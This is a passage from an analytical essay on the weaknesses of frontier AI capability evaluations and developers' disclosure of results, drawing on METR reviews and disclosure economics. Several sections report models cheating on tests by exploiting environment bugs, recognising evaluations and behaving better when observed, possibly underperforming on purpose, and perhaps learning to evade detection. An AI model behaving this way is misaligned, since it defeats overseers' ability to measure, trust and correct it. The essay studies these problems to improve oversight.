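Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To limit subjectivity, two of them usually scored each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies' safety teams for challenge. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Those seven included the falsification criterion, full details of elicitation and sample questions. Individual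 tests met fewer criteria. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

Developers can reasonably defend not committing to a fixed rule, because the science is young and new evidence may show that a test means something different from what its designers expected. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of worrying results, which the developer could later revise with an explanation. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, so publishing them would have required little extra work. If details are sensitive, STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body that vouches for them.

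Reporting has improved since then in some respects. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic compares the model with experts and gives levels of concern for individual tests, but it still doesn't state which combination of results would have changed its verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in OpenAI's framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group judges the level of risk by criteria that the framework doesn't detail. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

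### Significant uplift below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups but was still below CB-2. These findings are compatible because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. A model below CB-2 could still greatly help a team that already employs such a specialist, even though it couldn't fill that role for a team without one.

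Anterola and colleagues' terms for expected harm make the difference clearer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups want to develop a novel weapon. Ten have the necessary specialist, and each of these has a 2% chance of success. The other 90 have no chance. The expected number of successes is 0.2. A model that doubles the chances of the ten raises this to 0.4. A model that replaces the specialist, giving the other 90 a 2% chance too, raises it to 2. If specialists are this scarce, Anthropic has good reason to set its threshold at replacing the specialist. But the first model has still doubled the risk without crossing that threshold. If half the groups already had a specialist, doubling their chances would add as much risk as giving the other half a 2% chance.

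A finding of "CB-2 not crossed" does not mean that a model adds little to the danger from novel weapons. On the same evidence, the model would have crossed a threshold defined as significant uplift to well-resourced groups. Anthropic had adopted the substitution test only weeks before.

It is also unclear what result would show that a model had crossed CB-2. The most direct test would compare teams that have a specialist with teams that have only the model. Anthropic's crop-pathogen exercise with Mythos 5.1 had roughly this design, and the generalists largely closed the gap. But if plant pathologists with doctorates are too common to count as scarce experts, even a tie could not have shown that the model crossed the threshold. To show that, a developer would need to recruit some of the few people CB-2 describes and state beforehand how close the other teams would have to come to their results.

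### A survey of 16 employees

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6 in detail, with access to some unpublished material. One review, published in May 2026, covers the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

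METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the survey worked. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a probability below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and chosen that answer, so a unanimous result would have been consistent with a substantial risk.

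At first, three participants thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the probability below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

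Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents whose answers implied higher risk. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, the follow-up would have missed them. Following up this way could raise the survey's specificity by removing false alarms, but it could not raise the survey's sensitivity and might lower it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

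The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy at the time, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help to rule it in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had found in an earlier randomised trial with software developers.

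Two steps in the argument would have been weak even with a perfect survey. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for all other dangerous research, without giving evidence that automation would reach AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Second, Anthropic ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic's current threshold covers this case because it includes dramatic acceleration.

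METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had the results of its own tests and because the public had by then used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Readers on the day of release did not have that record of use. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been true, but its published argument did not give readers enough reason to believe it.

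METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%, as well as measures that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. In its August risk report, Anthropic kept its estimate of this risk at "low". A blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), found noticeably less conviction behind the estimate because the best task-based tests were saturated. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

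### What the alignment assessment could have missed

METR's other review, from March 2026, deals with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", partly because its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the assessment found no such evidence. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, but METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain". Anthropic's argument depends on the claim, because finding no evidence of hidden goals is reassuring only if the assessment would have exposed them.

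One reason for doubt was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR expected that models could recognise them as artificial. A model that recognised a test might behave well only during it. Anthropic generated new scenarios for each run to reduce the problem, but METR wanted to know how often the model recognised a test and how this changed its behaviour.

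METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Such cases serve as an informal positive control, because missing behaviour that was known to exist makes it more plausible that the assessment missed something worse. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different procedures for the two models and did not treat the comparison as rigorous. None of this amounts to evidence of a coherent hidden plan. Anthropic had not said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as such evidence, so readers could not tell how far the observed cases were from changing its conclusion.

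As in the other review, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use that had produced no major incident. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's comments and correspondence, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from its review of the new version. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing survey answer.

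The sabotage report used the same survey of 16 employees as evidence that the model's abilities were limited, but METR did not think the survey would reliably catch a dangerous capability as it emerged. In March 2026 METR still believed that developers could build tests that establish an upper limit on what current models can do, and recommended that Anthropic build them instead of relying on the survey.

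## How a test can miss a capability that is there

Tests that set a model real tasks don't depend on people's impressions of their own work, as a staff survey does, but they can still miss a dangerous capability. The testers may not bring out the model's best performance. The tasks may be too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones, or the scoring may be ambiguous. A study with human participants may be too small to detect the help a model gives them, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Any of these problems lowers the test's sensitivity, so a negative result leaves a higher probability that the model is dangerous.

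### Weak elicitation

The largest known error of this kind is the hacking score mentioned earlier, which rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the test, from Meta's suite CyberSecEval 2, covered buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. A team called Project Naptime raised the score by improving the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that the score reached 100% when the model had several attempts at each flaw. AI Lab Watch adds that the model did not have dangerous hacking capabilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore correct, although its score was a twentieth of what the model could reach.

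A similar gap appeared on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. On one subset, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Someone who read only Anthropic's figures would have seen two weak models with little progress between them. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch assumes that weaker elicitation explains the difference, but other differences in set-up may have contributed.

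Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. If 0.15 were the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts would be about 0.73 (1 − 0.85^8).

Whether a test should count success in any of several attempts depends on whether the user could tell which one worked. A hacker finds out immediately whether an exploit succeeds, so one success in ten may be as useful as ten in ten. But a novice with ten laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one works. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. By 2025, according to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving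 models a single attempt at AI research tasks.

Better training may have made newer models less dependent on scaffolding, which Barnett and Thiergart thought possible but very uncertain. Recent measurements show effects smaller than the twentyfold error on CyberSecEval 2 but still large enough to change a comparison between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every other model. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the combination that got the best performance from each model. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

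The fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the improvement across three successive OpenAI models, from 0.78 to 0.83. But for GPT-5.4, the tailored questions did no better than the fixed ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance which models a fixed set will suit. A developer that reuses prompts it tuned for an older model therefore can't assume they will work as well on a new one.

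METR (2026) saw larger shifts in January when it moved its main measurement to a revised set of tasks and new testing infrastructure. This measurement estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. Because METR changed the tasks and the infrastructure together, these figures can't show how much of the shift was due to elicitation, but they do show how much a score can depend on the testers' choices.

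Technical problems can also lower a model's performance in a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, with teams planning biological projects, the teams reported significant operational problems. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these may have come from particular products and tools rather than from the model's abilities. Someone with better software might avoid them.

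How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers assessing misuse only have to get more out of a model than an attacker could. Testers have advantages, such as versions without safety training and the ability to train a model further on dangerous tasks, so they can plausibly outdo amateurs. It is less plausible that they can outdo a state, especially one that has stolen the model and can work on it freely. If the concern is a model acting on its own, outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

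### Ceilings and ambiguous scores

METR estimates a model's time horizon from its results on more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that these tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate, and a few results can then change the estimate a lot.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had to decide what to do about cheating, by which it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The estimate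 depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

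Some evidence from another test suggests that a model that takes a shortcut could often have succeeded without it. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. When Anthropic improved its method of detecting unintended solutions, it found 11 more in the results of a system that used several copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers removed, and the system still solved eight. Eleven web-search problems are a small sample and weak evidence about long programming tasks. The correction lowered the overall score only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so how evaluators treat shortcuts hardly matters when a model seldom takes them.

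METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable way to form an estimate when a test fails. However, the trend mostly helps an outsider predict a model's capabilities before testing, and a test is most valuable for catching a model that departs from the trend.

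Scores can also be ambiguous when nobody cheats. In the planning exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model is far from enabling a dangerous project. But they also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. On those measures, the model's help is large and growing. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict, and doubts this method would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

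### Studies too small to exclude an effect

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work is to observe them doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous questions. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

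The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so a reader might conclude that the models gave no useful help.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The interval is this wide because the tasks were so hard that only nine people succeeded across both groups. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The result excludes a rate near 40% with models,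 because about 31 of the 77 novices in that group would then have succeeded. But it does not exclude the relative improvement they assumed, a factor of 2.15, which lies inside the interval.

A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues' trial had so few successes that they put its power at about 36% if models double the odds of success and 73% if they triple them. Suppose an outsider initially thought a doubling was as likely as no effect, and the trial had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. Learning only that the difference was not significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had been considering a tripling instead, it should fall to about 22%. By a standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the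 success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For novices using these models on tasks like these, an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times is therefore unlikely, but a doubling, no effect and some harm all remain possible. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with enough successes, though several versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar results.

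Other results suggested that the models helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This count overstates the evidence, because nobody reaches a later step of a task without passing the earlier ones. Intermediate steps are still worth measuring, because enough people complete them to allow a meaningful comparison.

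The participants' skill with language models also limited what the trial could show. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result, but more skilful prompting might have. The models dated from mid-2025. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

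### Models that recognise a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested can lower the test's sensitivity, even if the tasks are well chosen and the sample is large. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Public transcripts may differ from a company's real traffic, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

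Models often mention, without being prompted, that they may be in a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. The real-use figures include false alarms, so a model that mentions a test is not always right, but such mentions were much more common in the test.

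A model can also be aware of a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic had other evidence that it could often recognise them without saying so (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic now also examines models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits in which this method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema considers the true prevalence unclear because Anthropic's wording is confusing. Older figures aren't comparable because they use other methods. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives 13% for a September 2025 model, but counts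 only cases in which the model openly challenged the testers or refused to answer.

Evaluation awareness has also increased in models from developers other than Anthropic. In a review of Google's safety report, thezvi describes it as much higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

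The value of a negative finding depends on how much the model's awareness of being tested changes the result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming task that contained a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming problem with weak scoring, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the finding holds, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate partly measures how well it recognises a trap.

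Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In the OpenAI comparison, all six models did better in real use than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respects warnings. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed this correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The cases where models guessed wrong may have been harder for other reasons, and Infobae notes that the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately. Anthropic found that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic estimated neither the size nor the direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

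Most of this evidence is about how models behave, not what they can do. But a model that guesses wrongly what a test is for could also get a lower capability score. For example, it might mistake a difficult virology question for a test of whether it will refuse, and give a cautious, incomplete answer. A model could also underperform deliberately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report.

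These misses become more likely as models become more capable, because more capable models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and contrived obstacles. A new generation may therefore recognize a test environment as artificial even if the previous one did not. More capable models are also more likely to be dangerous to begin with, so a loss of sensitivity matters more for them. A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect many tests at once, so several negative results may share the same flaw.

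METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's ability to detect it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

Real use sometimes exposes what tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI points to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to act in unwanted ways, so the tests may have missed these failures for reasons other than evaluation awareness.

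### When tests overstate the danger, and when failure is informative

These errors make a model look less capable than it is, but a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The models scored at expert level on written biology tests, yet novices in the laboratory trial who had access to them were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without access. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches things that are hard to put into writing. The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, all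 of which would make a real attempt harder.

The trial was too small to show that high benchmark scores are harmless, but it gives some support to developers who declare a capability absent despite high scores. That argument is weaker for hacking, where a model can carry out an attack itself without relying on a person's hands-on skill.

A low score on an easy prerequisite can still be strong evidence that a capability is absent. In a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic reasoned this way about challenges in which a model must take control of a program through flaws in its code. It argued that a model without these skills would be unlikely to run an attack alone or help an expert much, because real systems are more complex and resist repeated intrusion.

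Good elicitation is still necessary. If Meta had used buffer overflows as such a prerequisite, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% would have ruled out a skill that the model turned out to have. Testers can guard against this by making the prerequisite as easy as possible and giving the model every help. Li and colleagues do this when they ask a model outright whether a transcript comes from a test. A model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. All 12 of their models could tell well above chance, so this method couldn't rule out evaluation awareness in any of them.

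Google faces the same difficulty with a broader set of prerequisites. To undermine human oversight, a model would need to understand its own situation and act undetected, so low scores on both would be reassuring. But in a passage that thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, before safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

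## What a developer chooses to test and to publish

The errors described so far can occur even when a developer tries hard to find a capability and publishes everything it learns. But the developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and a positive finding usually has consequences it would rather avoid, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Developers know how their models did on internal evaluations, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) much of this information remains undisclosed. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more than buyers about a product. They have worked out the conditions under which a self-interested seller will reveal everything, and what happens when those conditions fail.

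### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose three developers each test a model. Someone who saw the full results would put the probability of danger at 5% for one model, 20% for another and 50% for the third. (These figures and those in later examples are illustrative.) Each developer wants outsiders to think its model's probability of danger is as low as possible, and outsiders know only that the three cases are equally common.

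If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 25%, for every model. The developer of the 5% model can therefore lower outsiders' estimate for its model by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent developers have the other two models, so they raise their estimate for each to 35%. Now the developer of the 20% model gains by publishing too. Only the developer of the 50% model is still silent, so outsiders can infer its result without seeing it. Economists call this process unravelling.

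Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that even a monopolist who will never meet the same buyers again would disclose in this way. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller.

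Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

These results require that disclosure costs nothing, that the seller's statements are true and easy to check, and that buyers know what information the seller has. AI developers come closest to meeting the last condition when they have promised in advance to report a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' commitments to share evaluation results, with scores ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, partly because it had committed to publishing summaries. If it released a system card without a finding on novel weapons, readers would notice and could reasonably suspect a bad result.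 Google DeepMind's framework did not commit to publishing results. It stated only an aim to inform government authorities about models that reached a threshold and posed a material risk to public safety, so readers could have inferred less from a missing result.

Unravelling also requires a seller who always wants to look better on the same scale. AI developers have mixed motives, since a high biology score may attract customers and investors, who pay for capability. If Anthropic only wanted to look safe, its cautious CB-1 conclusion about its recent models would be hard to explain.

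Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Similarly, if a developer runs 20 comparable tests and describes five, readers should assume that the other 15 results were no more reassuring than the weakest of the five. But they can do this only if they know that the developer ran 20 tests.

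### When outsiders do not know what a developer has found

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors cannot tell whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

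In the example of the three developers, suppose that each has a 50% chance of having run the test, and that a developer without results can't prove it has none. Developers that find 5% or 20% still publish. The silent developers are now those that didn't test, whose models average 25%, and those that tested and found 50%. Outsiders therefore estimate about 31% for any silent developer. That makes a developer that found 50% look 19 percentage points better than it is, and makes untested developers look about 6 points worse on average.

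If outsiders think it 90% likely that a developer ran the test, their estimate when it stays silent rises to about 44%, and the developer gains much less by hiding a bad result. Dye similarly reports in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosing it. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a developer's silence if they know which tests it ran, even without the results.

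DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz give the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. If employers don't know that she submitted it, she can keep a rejection to herself. An AI developer can likewise withhold the result of an exploratory test that no policy requires. It could also repeat a required test and publish only the most reassuring run. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, one negative run lowers the estimated probability that a model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 3%. But if the developer ran the test three independent times and published a negative result if any run was negative, the correct figure would be about 6%, even though the published result would look the same.

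Developers can also conceal bad results because tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test sometimes fails to give an answer. The seller announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers cannot distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. Capability tests often produce results that are hard to interpret, as METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol did, so it is difficult for outsiders to recognise when a developer is calling a bad result inconclusive.

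Unlike Grossman's buyers, who know that they want to count apples, people assessing an AI company may not know which information to ask for until they have seen it. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies could redact whatever they chose from the information they shared for METR's Frontier Risk Report. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it, and many new considerations came up once they could talk to a wider range of colleagues.

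### When publishing is costly

A developer may also stay silent because disclosure would be costly, as Robert Verrecchia argued about companies in 1983. Silence may therefore mean that the news is bad, or only that revealing it would be costly, as Gilson explains in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*.

Suppose that publishing has drawbacks for each of the three developers, so that each publishes only if doing so lowers outsiders' estimate for its model by more than 18 points. If all three are silent at first, the developer of the 5% model still publishes, because this lowers the estimate for its model by 20 points. The estimate for the two remaining models then rises to 35%. Publishing would now lower the estimate for the 20% model by only 15 points, so its developer stays silent, and outsiders cannot tell it from the developer of the 50% model.

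Whether a developer publishes depends on what outsiders expect as well as on costs. If outsiders had expected the developer of the 20% model to publish, they would have read its silence as 50%. Publishing would then have gained it 30 points, which is more than the cost. Either publishing or silence can therefore persist as an industry custom, even if the costs are the same.

Disclosure carries risks for AI developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reports companies' concern that organisations with poor security will leak what they share, exposing trade secrets or damaging the company's reputation. Detailed results can also help attackers, though how much depends on what attackers could find for themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, argues that as AI makes software flaws easy to find, adversaries will find them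 with or without disclosure. This weakens the case for secrecy about software flaws, but not necessarily about biological methods that few people could work out.

Security concerns cannot explain every gap in a system card. Reed and colleagues suggest that such concerns may deter developers from publishing sample questions about biological weapons. But they also found that some missing details, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts, were ones developers could get from a benchmark's original paper. Publishing these would take almost no work and reveal no secrets.

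Gilson thinks Verrecchia's argument matters much less when one company buys another, because the two sides can negotiate and sign a confidentiality agreement. AI developers could similarly give different audiences different amounts of detail. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. The public would then have to rely on those bodies' word, but a developer could no longer cite security as a reason for telling nobody.

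A remedy for one cause of withholding results may not work for another. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who can disclose news to investors who have information of their own. If disclosure is costly, the manager is more likely to disclose when the market is more liquid. If investors doubt that the manager knows anything, greater liquidity can make disclosure less likely. Public information can also lead the manager to disclose more, rather than replacing disclosure. If AI developers respond similarly, test results published by outsiders could lead them to publish more of their own.

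### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the speaker cannot lie. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the opposite case, in which the speaker can make any statement freely and the listener cannot verify it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. They can still be informative, but only as far as the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

Suppose a regulator permits release only if the probability of danger is at most 15%. A developer has one of the three models and knows which. It would choose not to release the 50% model, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the company, but it wants to release either of the others. If it says "this is safe to release", the regulator can infer that the model is one of those two. Their average probability of danger is 12.5%, so the regulator permits release. Without the statement, the regulator would have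 estimated 25% and refused.

The regulator would like to stop the 20% model, but no wording could distinguish it from the 5% one, because the developer would use the more reassuring words for both. If the developer wanted to release all three models, it would call each of them safe, so the regulator would learn nothing from the statement and would refuse to allow their release.

Outsiders can verify only part of a negative declaration. They can repeat some tests on a released model, so a developer that falsified those scores would risk exposure, and in some places the law penalises false statements. But outsiders cannot repeat tests on a helpful-only version that the company never released, or check how staff weighed the results. Grossman similarly distinguishes a doctor's claim to have attended a particular medical school, which can be checked, from a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in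 the world, which is too vague to verify. The statement that a model cannot "functionally substitute" for scarce experts is closer to the second claim unless the developer says what evidence would have shown otherwise.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably. It argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a model card has to agree with the developer's acceptable-use policy and licence. Outsiders can check the three documents against each other, and a contradiction would be informative. Agreement would be less informative, because a developer can leave the same result out of all three.

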